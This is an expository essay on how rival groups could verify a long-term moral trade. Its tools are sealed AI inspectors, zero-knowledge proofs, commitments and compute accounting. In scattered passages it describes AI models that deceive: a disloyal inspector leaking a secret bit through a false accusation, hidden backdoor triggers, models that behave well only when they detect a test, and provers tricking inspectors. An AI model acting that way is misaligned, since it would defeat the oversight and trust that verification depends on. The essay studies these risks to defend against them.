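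Information can also leak in ways the formula does not count. The time a computer takes to answer, the power it draws and the radiation it gives off can reveal something about what it is processing. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes. The formula also leaves out what anyone other than the verifier learns. In one mode of Rowstron's prototype, the auditor sends its harder questions to a commercial model outside the enclave, so the company that runs that model sees some of the private data.

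A disloyal inspector could also use an allowed answer to send a hidden message. A reader's comment on *Auditor in a box* describes an inspector that falsely reports a breach to signal that the other side has adopted a certain secret technique. The accusation would fail on appeal, but the message would already have arrived, and that single bit may be the information the nature group most wanted to keep secret.

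The limit on leakage does not affect whether the answers are true. A box that always answered "no breach" would reveal nothing, but its answers would be useless for verification.

### Testing one mind and searching a whole system

Two research organisations have described such inspectors, for somewhat different jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, considers how one country could test another's AI models. Thorough testing requires direct access to a model, which a country would hesitate to give to a rival's experts. The two countries might instead jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust to run the tests and release only a harmless result. Scher and Thiergart rate AI work of this kind as moderately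 feasible after one to four years of research. They warn that a model capable enough for some jobs may not be trustworthy enough to do them.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from 2026, describes an auditor that any organisation could use to prove something to another. The two organisations choose the questions together. The auditor goes through all of the first organisation's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its conclusions, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the operators delete the data. In a more ambitious version, robots might visit the offices and interview staff.

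MIRI's bot tests a particular object, while Forethought's auditor searches an organisation and has to judge whether it has seen everything. Verifying the nature group's two promises requires both kinds of inspection. To count energy towards the quota, an inspector has to examine the minds that the group chooses to show and decide whether they are happy. To check the ban, it has to search for minds that the group may have hidden.

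After a search, a bare "no breach" is hard to interpret, because the inspector might have examined everything or might have opened only two files. Forethought's auditor addresses this by reporting on its access, but a free-form report could leak a lot of information. As a compromise, the inspector could give two yes-or-no answers: whether it found a breach, and whether it saw enough to tell. Over 300 inspections, this would double the maximum leakage from 300 bits to 600, which seems acceptable for learning which "no breach" results are informative.

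Access is also the weak point of both designs. An inspector on a sealed computer sees only what the prover shows it, and a skilled prover could show it a convincing imitation. Forethought suggests that early prototypes should try to detect whether their surroundings are counterfeit. The same reader of *Auditor in a box* would rather have the inspector query the prover's machines than rely on files the prover submits, which are easy to alter. Neither measure would reveal a computer that the nature group had left out of its accounts.

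If copies of the inspector visit every system, an honest nature group will also face more false accusations. *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeals process. If an accusation is false, some fact should show this, and the accused party has every reason to produce it. The inspector considers that fact inside the sealed environment, so the appeal does not expose the private data. Because false accusations can be appealed, the groups could make the inspector quicker to accuse, so that it misses fewer breaches. A guilty party could try one excuse after another until one worked, so the system keeps a public record of every failed appeal. Each appeal produces another answer, which has to count towards the limit on leakage.

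Many appeals would be about what the terms mean, such as whether the ban covers a gazelle killed by a lion. The groups could leave these questions to the AI arbiter that interprets their agreement. The arbiter would not need access to any secrets, because either side could describe a type of case and argue about it openly. Its ruling would become part of the inspector's instructions, leaving the inspector less to interpret in private, where nobody can check its reasoning.

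### How rivals could come to trust one inspector

Neither group would accept an inspector that the other had built alone. The nature group would worry that an inspector built by the welfare group was secretly passing information back to it, and the welfare group would worry that one built by the nature group was helping to hide violations.

The trading groups could build an inspector together. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests that groups with serious disagreements about values could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise between them. An inspector should be easier to agree on, because it only has to answer a narrow question honestly and does not have to weigh one group's values against the other's. But joint development gives little protection to a group whose engineers cannot follow the others' work.

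A complete record of the inspector's training would help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could repeat parts of a model's training to confirm that the record is genuine, then read it to see what the developers taught the model. They are particularly concerned about hidden triggers, which would make a model ignore its rules when it receives a certain signal. The groups would also have to confirm that the model in the sealed computer is the one the recorded training produced.

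Each side could then take a copy of the finished model to its own laboratory and test it as often as it likes, as Schneier notes. But the nature group could also use its copy to practise deceiving the inspector. *Auditor in a box* suggests agreeing on several models and choosing one at random at the last moment, so that a deception would have to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own detector for attempts at deception, which the other side cannot study in advance. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes running tests inside enclaves, so that a model's owner and an auditor who do not trust each other can both protect sensitive data. The groups could use the same method to keep their test questions secret from each other.

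Several inspectors could also vote. If five inspectors each make a mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five learned from similar data, they will often be wrong together, and voting will help little. Voting is also less useful against bias when only two groups are involved. If each group supplies one inspector and both must agree before an accusation counts, the nature group can block every accusation with a lenient inspector. If one accusation is enough, the welfare group can accuse whenever it likes. If each group supplies two and they choose a fifth together, the fifth decides every dispute, so the groups still need one inspector that both trust. The comment on *Auditor in a box* avoids this by using five models from five companies in five countries. The two groups would similarly need inspectors from parties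 with no stake in the deal.

*AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed proposal for testing loyalty. An institution that relies on AI systems would check that they still share its goals by putting copies of them through simulations of important situations, especially ones in which disloyalty would do great harm. The testers should be at least as capable as the system they are testing, so that they notice any flaw that would reveal the simulation and recognise harmful actions. To test a stronger system, the institution could use a larger number of slightly weaker testers with more computing power.

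The testers would also look inside the system with interpretability tools. It would be a warning sign if the system were trying to work out whether it was being tested. With good enough tools, the testers might even be able to make it believe that a test situation was real and see what it did. They could not produce some situations, such as one that unfolds over a very long time, so Forethought proposes supervising the system closely whenever it meets something unprecedented.

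These tests would be harder for two rivals than for one institution. A group that found a flaw in its own favour would keep quiet about it, so each would have to test separately for flaws that could hurt it. That works only if their abilities are roughly equal. If the nature group had much better AI, it might be able to build in a flaw that the welfare group would never find.

The welfare group might also object to the tests. Forethought warns that copying, testing and resetting AI systems could be seriously wrong if those systems have moral status, although it thinks developers may be able to design systems that would not be harmed by this treatment. An inspector clever enough to recognise suffering in unfamiliar minds might itself be a mind, and the groups would create and erase a copy of it for every visit. They would have to decide whether the ban on suffering minds covers the inspectors.

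### Who checks the inspector

The welfare group can trust the verdict only if it trusts the model, which requires trusting the chip that runs it, which in turn requires trusting either the factory that made the chip or the instruments the group uses to examine it. Forethought noted the same regress in machines that enforce a treaty. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concedes that cryptographic audits of software also require trust, though they move it somewhere else.

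A hidden flaw in the inspector would limit what repeated inspections could show. Suppose the welfare group thinks there is a 5% chance that the nature group has broken the ban and, if it has, a 50% chance that it has also corrupted the inspector. Suppose also that a sound inspector never accuses an honest group. Each clean verdict lowers the estimated chance of a breach, but a corrupted inspector would always give a clean verdict. After any number of them, the chance of a breach is still at least 0.025/(0.025 + 0.95), or about 2.6%. To lower it further, the welfare group has to examine the inspector itself.

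The regress is less of a problem if the nature group uses one design of sealed computer in all its systems, because the welfare group could take samples apart. If the nature group builds 100 of these computers and the welfare group picks 99 at random to dismantle, a single doctored one has a 1% chance of being the one that gets used. The method fails if the welfare group cannot recognise a doctored computer when it opens one.

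Another approach does not need a chip that both sides trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on repeating computations and comparing the results, combined with physical monitoring. In the moral trade, each group would run the same inspection on a computer it had built itself. If the verdicts matched, a doctored chip could have changed them only if both computers had gone wrong in the same way, which is unlikely when their builders want opposite things. The nature group's secrets would pass through a computer that the welfare group had built, so the nature group would have to control everything that entered or left it. For this reason, MIRI's design concentrates on controlling the movement of information. This seems the best available answer to the regress, because the walls and cables around a computer are easier to check than the billions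 of parts inside a chip. But it would not reveal a flaw in the model, since both computers would run the same one.

### Today's models as judges

In March 2025, Schneier called AI go-betweens "still mostly science fiction". A year later, Rowstron tried one on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. The auditor checked five general properties of each, such as whether the code implemented the system described in the paper. Rowstron also gave it the wrong code for some papers, and it distinguished the right code from the wrong. Current models can therefore answer some questions that have no precise formula. But these researchers had published their code openly, while a nature group that was breaking the ban would prepare its records to mislead the inspector. Rowstron accepts that an auditor has to read whatever the prover gives it, which may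 include material meant to influence its verdict. The design does not prevent this, but it keeps a tamper-evident record of what the auditor read. *Auditor in a box* also reports that nobody who really wanted to break its prototype has tried.

Shumailov and colleagues found a different weakness in an earlier experiment. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check whether colourings of random networks gave neighbouring points different colours. When the model approved a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. An inspector like that would wrongly accuse most honest partners. The researchers also found that the model was better at writing a program to do the check than at doing the check itself. Their remedy, to have the model write the program, is still sensible even though today's models are far stronger. An AI inspector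 could similarly leave the energy accounts to ordinary software and use its own judgement only for questions such as whether a mind is happy.

An AI inspector's impartiality is harder to establish than its accuracy. Forethought's 2026 sketches conclude that AI systems cannot yet offer the verifiable neutrality that an arbiter in serious disputes would need, or handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events. Current models can often detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test in both groups' laboratories and still fail in use, so good test results are weaker evidence of loyalty than they appear.

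Models that act as judges also tend to prefer their own output to better work by others. If the nature group used the same model as the inspector, or a closely related one, to write its records or design its minds, the inspector might judge them too leniently even if nobody had tampered with it. The groups could reduce this risk by choosing an inspector from a family of models that neither uses for anything else.

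## Zero-knowledge proofs of how resources were used

Deciding whether a mind is happy takes judgement, but once the two groups agree on which energy counts as spent on happy minds, checking the rest of the quota promise is arithmetic. The nature group could publish every system's energy accounts and let the welfare group add them up, but the accounts might reveal its defences and its most important industries. A zero-knowledge proof would let the nature group show that the total meets the quota without publishing the figures. The welfare group could check the proof on its own computer, so it would not have to trust an AI inspector or the chip the inspector runs on.

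### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof usually reveals more than the fact it proves. For example, the obvious way to prove that a network has a round trip visiting every point exactly once is to show the trip, which gives away the route. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives this example and proposes a different kind of proof, in which the verifier asks questions that depend on its own coin tosses and the prover must answer them.

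Such a proof is complete if an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement. It is sound if no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, even if it departs from the agreed questions to try to learn more. This sense of completeness is unrelated to the completeness of the accounts, which means that the prover's records cover every resource it holds.

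Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier only has to trust that its own coin tosses are random. It does not need to trust the prover or know how the prover works. Their definition allows the prover unlimited computing power, which would matter to a welfare group whose partner had much better AI.

### Colouring a map in secret

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) describes a simple example that uses locked boxes. The prover claims it can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Some maps can't be coloured this way, and for large maps it can be very hard to tell whether they can. Each round goes as follows.

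1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that everything red might become blue, and locks each country's colour in a separate box.
2. The verifier picks one border at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the boxes for the two countries on that border.
4. The verifier opens both boxes and checks that they contain different colours.

If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail the check. The verifier therefore catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/100 in each round, and the prover escapes detection for 500 rounds with probability at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Goldreich and colleagues set the number of rounds to the square of the number of borders, which is 10,000 for this map. Over that many rounds, a cheating prover would escape detection less than once in 10⁴³ attempts.

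An honest prover reveals only two different colours in each round, and because it shuffles the colours every time, the verifier cannot piece together the colouring. Goldreich and colleagues prove this by showing that the verifier could have produced a convincing record of the exchange by itself. It would guess a border, put two different random colours in the boxes for the two sides of that border and meaningless contents in the others, and then pick a border in its usual way. It would keep the round if the pick matched the guess, and otherwise discard it and try again. With 100 borders, this takes about 100 tries per round. Since anyone could make such a record without knowing a valid colouring, the verifier cannot have learned anything about the colouring from the real exchange.

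For the same reason, a record of the exchange would not convince anybody else. This would be a problem if a third party held the nature group's deposit and had to decide whether to return it. The prover usually solves this by calculating the verifier's questions from the locked boxes with a public scrambling function, called a hash function, so anyone can check the result later. But the prover can then keep trying in private until it gets questions that suit it. A 0.7% chance of success would be far too high, because a cheat would succeed after about 150 attempts on average.

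Goldreich and colleagues proved that, if secure encryption exists, there is a zero-knowledge proof for every statement that someone with the right evidence could quickly confirm. One can translate any such statement into a map that has a valid colouring exactly when the statement is true, so proving that the map can be coloured proves the statement. This includes claims about energy accounts, since anyone who saw the accounts could quickly add them up. The map would be enormous, though, and there are more direct methods for sums.

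### Proving the quota from sealed accounts

Suppose that the nature group's account for each system gives the total energy *E* and the energy *U* that went to the agreed use, happy minds. It has kept the quota if

10 × (sum of *U*) − (sum of *E*) ≥ 0.

The digital equivalent of a locked box is a commitment, a sealed record that hides its content and that the prover cannot change later. A Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, also lets anyone add up sealed figures without opening them. The two groups agree on a form of multiplication in which powers repeat after a very large prime number of steps, *q*, and on two public starting values, *g* and *h*. To seal a figure *v*, the nature group picks a secret random number *r* and publishes

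*C* = *g*ᵛ*h*ʳ.

To open it, the group reveals *v* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

No amount of computing power can show which figure is inside the seal, because for every other possible figure, exactly one random number would have produced the same *C*. To change the figure later, the nature group would have to find another pair of figure and random number that produces the same *C*. But anyone who knows two such pairs can work out which power of *g* equals *h*. Finding that power is called the discrete logarithm problem, and no ordinary computer can solve it in a reasonable time if the groups choose a large enough *q*. The groups also have to choose *h* so that neither of them knows that power in advance, for instance by calculating *h* from a public phrase.

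Multiplying two commitments adds the figures inside them:

*g*ᵛ*h*ʳ × *g*ʷ*h*ˢ = *g*ᵛ⁺ʷ*h*ʳ⁺ˢ.

The welfare group can therefore multiply all the sealed *U* figures together, raise the product to the tenth power, and divide by the product of the sealed *E* figures. This gives it a commitment to 10 × (sum of *U*) − (sum of *E*) without seeing any of the figures.

The nature group must then prove that the sealed difference is not negative. Because powers repeat after *q* steps, a commitment to −5 is also a commitment to *q* − 5, which is a huge positive number. A range proof shows that the difference lies between zero and an agreed limit far below *q*. The nature group writes the difference in binary, seals each digit separately, and gives a short zero-knowledge proof that every seal contains either 0 or 1. The welfare group combines the sealed digits, weighting each by its place value, and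 checks that they match the commitment it calculated. If all 1,000 stars were like the Sun and the group counted every joule for a year, 127 binary digits would be enough. A typical *q* has about 256, so a negative difference would not fit in 127.

Suppose three systems use 500, 300 and 200 units of energy and spend 0, 30 and 80 of them on happy minds. The sums are 1,000 and 110, so the difference is 10 × 110 − 1,000 = 100 and the proof succeeds. The welfare group learns that the difference is at least zero, but not that it is 100. If the three systems had spent only 60 units on happy minds, the group giving the proof could try to cheat by adding a fictitious fourth system with a total of −400 units. That would reduce the sum of *E* to 600 and make the difference zero. The group giving the proof therefore also has to prove that *U* is between 0 and *E*, inclusive, in each system.

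For 1,000 systems, this comes to about 228,000 sealed digits a year, which an ordinary computer could prepare and check in minutes. From each proof, the welfare group learns only that the nature group met the quota that year. If the deal allows the nature group to make up for a bad year, the group can combine a century of accounts and prove that it met the quota over the whole period.

### Checking a long computation with little work

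Other promises involve more than addition. The welfare group could seal its ships' flight logs and prove that no recorded position was within a light-year of a listed star. The nature group could prove that every program in its sealed computing records was on a list of approved designs, without showing which ones it ran. It could also run the agreed AI inspector on its own sealed records and prove that the model's answer was "no breach". The welfare group would still have to trust the model, but not the chip it ran on.

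A succinct proof lets the welfare group check a computation with far less work than repeating it, however long the computation was. A common building block of such proofs is the sumcheck protocol, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as a way to check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. For example, a sum of about a trillion terms takes 40 rounds.

To use it, the prover gives each term a label of 40 binary digits and finds a formula that turns the digits of each label into the matching term. The formula also works for numbers other than 0 and 1. In the first round, the prover leaves the first digit as an unknown, *x*, adds up the terms over the other 39 digits, and sends the result, a short polynomial *p*(*x*). The verifier checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) equals the claimed total. If the total is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass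 this check. The verifier then picks a random number from a huge range and asks the prover to justify the value of *p* there. Two different short polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false polynomial will almost certainly give a false value, and the prover will have to defend another false claim, about half as many terms. After 40 rounds, one value of the formula remains, and the verifier checks it against a commitment that the prover made before the rounds began.

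The sumcheck protocol suits neural networks well because much of their computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in a matrix product is a sum. For steps that are awkward to write as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

### What it costs to prove that a neural network ran

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how demanding such proofs are to produce for several language models. Xia and colleagues timed six provers, the programs that generate proofs. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues built a prover, described in *DeepProve* (2026), that proves the generation of a whole text at once. *DiFR* (2025) collects measurements of earlier systems. The table shows some of the results. A token is a word or part of a word, and fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further.

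| Task | Parameters | Proving time | Compared with ordinary running | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 or Gemma 3 generates text | 124 or 270 million | 0.3 or 0.7 seconds per token | 24 to about 1,000 times as long | Gailly and colleagues; overhead as cited by Xia and colleagues |
| One of LLaMA-2's 32 layers reads 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 48 seconds | 249 times as long | Xia and colleagues |
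| LLaMA-2 generates one token | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds | Not given | *DiFR* |
| LLaMA-2 goes through one step of fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 253 seconds | 11,100 times as long | Xia and colleagues |

At 48 seconds a layer, the whole LLaMA-2 model would take about 25 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports only 388 seconds for the same model and prover, so hardware and settings evidently make a large difference. The resulting proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check.

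Proving is slow partly because AI chips work with short, rounded numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers that may be 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that this adds up to about 2.9 terabytes of memory over the course of the proof for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Generating proofs is quickly getting faster. DeepProve is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems, and spreading the work over several machines raised its speed from 174 tokens a minute to 1,855. The company Attestable has announced proofs at 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that, as of August 2026, the company had not said which proof system it used, so nobody else could review the soundness analysis. A group dealing with a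 rival would need that review before it relied on the proofs.

Even an overhead of 249 times would rule out proving everything the happy minds do. If energy use rises in proportion to time, proving every step of minds that use 10% of the nature group's energy would take about 25 times the group's total energy. The group would have to prove a random sample of steps instead. Proving one step in 25,000 would add about 1% to the energy needed to run the minds.

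Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose an arrangement like this for checking how a developer trained an AI model. The developer publishes short fingerprints of its intermediate results during training, and an auditor later picks random steps for it to prove. An earlier estimate put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a working prototype would take about three years.

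Sampling would limit the nature group's proofs in the same way it limits visits, because a random sample of steps would probably miss a single mind that suffered for an hour.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about sealed accounts cannot show that the accounts are true. If the nature group spent 60 units of energy on happy minds but sealed the number 110, its proof would be valid even though it had broken its promise. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise the same problem for AI training, where a developer that produces all the fingerprints itself could invent a consistent record of a computation that never took place. Their auditor therefore installs a device on the developer's network cables to record what the machines send each other. The groups would also need physical checks for false or missing entries.

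The parties also have to write the promise as a program. They can do this for a sum of energy figures, but "no suffering minds" is hard to write as a program because, as Shumailov and colleagues pointed out, ordinary language has no exact mathematical meaning. AI inspectors can assess such a promise, but a proof that the inspector ran correctly would show only that the agreed model gave a certain answer, not that the answer was right.

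Even an exact program may check less than its users assume. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a company proves that it ran a model of the promised size, but has chosen the model's numbers so that most of the computation does nothing. The nature group could use the same trick to prove that it had run a vast approved mind when only a tiny part of it did anything. Xia and colleagues also found that one version of zkLLM's code did not tie its proofs to the model's numbers, so a proof remained valid after the researchers changed those numbers.

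Google researchers recently used a zero-knowledge proof to show that they had found a way for a future quantum computer to break a common form of encryption with fewer computing resources, while keeping the method secret. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* gives the proof. Their program counted the secret design's operations and parts and tested whether the design calculated the right function, yet the security firm Trail of Bits reports defeating the proof in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The trading groups would need to examine their own program at least as carefully as Trail of Bits examined Google's, because it might stay in use for thousands of years.

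### How long the assumptions last

Pedersen commitments bind the prover only while the discrete logarithm problem remains hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could solve the 256-bit version used in many such commitments in a few minutes. A nature group with such a machine could open any of its commitments to any figure it liked, so it could prove that it had met the quota in a year when it had spent nothing on happy minds.

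No commitment can be unconditionally secure for both sides. If a commitment is equally consistent with every figure, a prover with enough computing power can find a way to open it to a different one. Goldreich and colleagues use encryption that has only one possible decryption, so the prover can't change its answer even with unlimited computing power, but a verifier with enough computing power could read it. The groups therefore have to choose which of them is at risk if the computational assumption fails. Pedersen commitments would then let the nature group deceive the welfare group, while encrypted ones would reveal the nature group's secrets.

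For a very long deal, it seems better to use commitments that hide their contents unconditionally. If someone finds a fast way to solve the discrete logarithm problem in the year 3000, a proof that the welfare group checked in 2900 is still good evidence, because the nature group could not have cheated at the time. Only later proofs and old commitments that the nature group has yet to open become unreliable. If the accounts were hidden by encryption instead, breaking it would let the welfare group read every account it has kept since the deal began.

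The groups could also switch to mathematics that quantum computers are not known to break. Xia and colleagues describe proofs based on hash functions as "plausibly post-quantum". However, hash functions cannot be used to add up sealed figures, so the nature group would have to include the addition in its proof, making the proof longer. Other schemes rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

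But problems that are hard for quantum computers may have undiscovered weaknesses. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice; the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

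The attack is specific to HAWK, whose users could have restored its security by doubling the key size. Other schemes have failed more completely. SIKE, another candidate for resisting quantum computers, can be broken in an hour on a laptop. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes on a test called CryptanalysisBench. Anthropic has also found slightly faster attacks (by less than tenfold) on Poseidon, a hash function that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use in their design.

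A small risk adds up over a long deal. If an assumption had a 0.01% chance of failing each century, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a million years. The groups could seal each figure under two unrelated schemes and prove that the contents match, so the nature group would have to break both schemes to change a figure. They could also replace a scheme whenever it began to look weak.

They would have to do so before either side could exploit the weakness. HAWK's designers withdrew it after the attack, and Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, considers the episode encouraging because public review worked. But Anthropic wanted the flaw known and told the designers in advance. If the nature group's AI secretly broke the commitments, the group could keep issuing false proofs that looked valid, and it would have a strong reason not to disclose the break.

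## Making sure the records match the physical resources

Even if nobody breaks the cryptography, a valid proof about the nature group's accounts can mislead the welfare group if an entry is false or missing. The nature group might seal the number 110 after spending only 60 units, or it might leave out something it owns. An inspector can catch a false entry by visiting the site and comparing the entry with the machines there, but if an entry is missing, the accounts don't show the inspector where to look.

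### One unlisted system

Suppose each of the nature group's 1,000 listed systems supplies one unit of energy, and the group spends 100 units on happy minds. Its quota proof is valid and every figure in it is true. But the group also runs another system of the same size, around a faint star that is on neither group's list. The group therefore spends 100/1,001, or 9.99%, of its energy on happy minds, narrowly breaking its promise of 10%. With 100 hidden systems of that size, the share would be 9.1%, and the proof would still be valid.

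Random inspection also misses the hidden system, because inspectors choose only from the listed ones. The welfare group could search all 1,000 listed systems perfectly and find nothing, even if the hidden one were full of suffering minds.

The groups can protect the quota with a safety margin. If the welfare group can rule out hidden energy greater than 5% of the declared total, the nature group can prove it kept its promise by spending 10.5% of that total on happy minds. A margin doesn't help with the ban, because one hidden system is enough to break it. The site promise doesn't depend on complete accounts, because it covers 300 named systems.

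### Accounting for every computer

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, address both gaps for rival states that want to restrict each other's AI projects. They propose that each state account for all its large-scale computing, so that the other can trace every big block of computer time to a permitted activity. The verifier has to confirm four claims:

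1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres big enough to matter.

If all four claims are true, the state must be complying. A cheat will look for the claim that is easiest to fake, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest check. In the moral trade, the first claim is that the happy minds really ran, and the second is that they were happy, which an AI inspector would judge. The third and fourth together establish that the accounts are complete.

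Baker and colleagues chose to track computers because AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms are easy to hide. This reasoning only partly suits the nature group, because its quota covers all its energy. Its ban also covers minds that do not run on chips, such as those of gazelles, which even a perfect list of computers would leave out.

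Some promises need fewer checks. Baker and colleagues note that if a rule only requires certain work to be done, the verifier just has to confirm that the work took place. The nature group's quota would become a rule of this kind if the group promised a fixed amount of energy, such as the output of 100 Suns, instead of 10% of its energy. The welfare group could then ignore the nature group's other resources when checking the quota, but it would no longer get a share of any growth. The ban cannot be simplified this way, because verifying that something never happens requires all four checks.

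### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sets of checks, which they call layers. Each could in principle support all four claims, so one layer could still catch a cheat who had defeated another.

| Layer | How it works | What it could catch | Readiness, as Baker and colleagues judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of what they run, or refuse forbidden work | False claims and secret work; locked chips would be useless in hidden sites | Severe unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
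| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between machines and compare it with the declared work | False claims and secret work at known sites | Analysis unsolved; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of activity | Secret work at known sites; rerunning samples catches false claims | Can be added to existing chips, but imprecise and partly unsolved |
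| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report breaches safely | Any breach that staff know about | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Any breach that staff reveal by accident | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Any breach, even without the prover's help | Already exists; reliability unclear |

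The taps and sensors alone are not enough to deal with hidden sites. One option is to track chips from manufacture to destruction. Another is to put them in tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified with the six layers, but they expect that cheaters could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

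Chips' own security features have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Replacing four million leading AI chips to fix a flaw built into the hardware would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 per chip.

The three layers that rely on people need much less new technology. In one version of the whistleblower programme, the prover regularly sends staff to a building that the verifier controls. Every visit lasts the same time, so the prover cannot tell who reported a breach. Such programmes work best when a breach needs many accomplices, and large AI projects can involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. The number of people needed will fall as AI systems take over more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring those systems to report breaches, although somebody would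 then have to check that the prover had not removed this behaviour.

### How a power meter can miss a fifth of the work

The sensor layer comes closest to ordinary bookkeeping. The verifier measures how long the chips were active and works out how much of that time the declared work would have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency).

Suppose the nature group runs 1,000 chips for 100 hours, or 100,000 chip-hours. Each chip has a theoretical peak of 1,000 units of work an hour, and the group declares 40 million units. If chips in practice reach 50% of their peak, which Baker and colleagues say is common in AI training, the declared work takes 80,000 chip-hours and the group has to account for the other 20,000. If they can reach at most 40%, the declared work takes all 100,000. A verifier who does not know which figure is right cannot tell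 whether a fifth of the computer time went to something secret.

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume a high efficiency and help honest provers reach it. The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, but different kinds of work use different amounts of energy per operation. A power reading may therefore give only a "menu of options" for what a chip did, and the prover would have to produce the results of one of them.

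A prover could hide work by misreporting which machine did which job. Suppose that in one day, one machine can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover gives each machine the job it does best and completes 200 units of each job. It then declares that each machine did the other job. The declaration accounts for a full day on both machines but omits 100 units of each job. To prevent this, the verifier can reject any declaration in which swapping the jobs would have completed much more work.

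These methods are meant for rules that can tolerate some error. Baker and colleagues consider only computing that occupies thousands of top-end chips for months. Even one thousand H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, draw about 700 kilowatts, as much power as 35,000 human brains. The sensors could help to check the quota, but a nature group could break the ban many thousands of times over without using that much computing.

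### Taps, fingerprints and recomputation

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the 2026 working draft that replaces a shared trusted chip with repeated computations, describes in more detail how to catch false claims and secret work at known sites.

1. The prover arranges its machines in closed units, for instance of a few hundred AI chips each. Only monitored cables lead in or out.
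2. A tap on each cable copies the traffic and calculates a digital fingerprint of each batch of data. The tap's circuits are fixed and very simple, which leaves little for anyone to hack.
3. The fingerprints go to both sides. The prover calculates them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the original data, which the fingerprints now bind it to, and writes a list of what each stretch of traffic contains.
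5. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random. The prover must feed the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
6. The room contains at least three small computer clusters. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them. Every cluster checks the data against the fingerprints, repeats the computation and looks for forbidden uses.
7. If the clusters agree, the room releases a minimal result, such as the fingerprints it checked. Both sides see everything that leaves.

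A prover that cannot produce the matching data fails the check immediately. If a repeated computation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate. They also need to limit how many faults they tolerate, because the verifier's equipment could be designed to cause a fault that leaks one bit of secret information.

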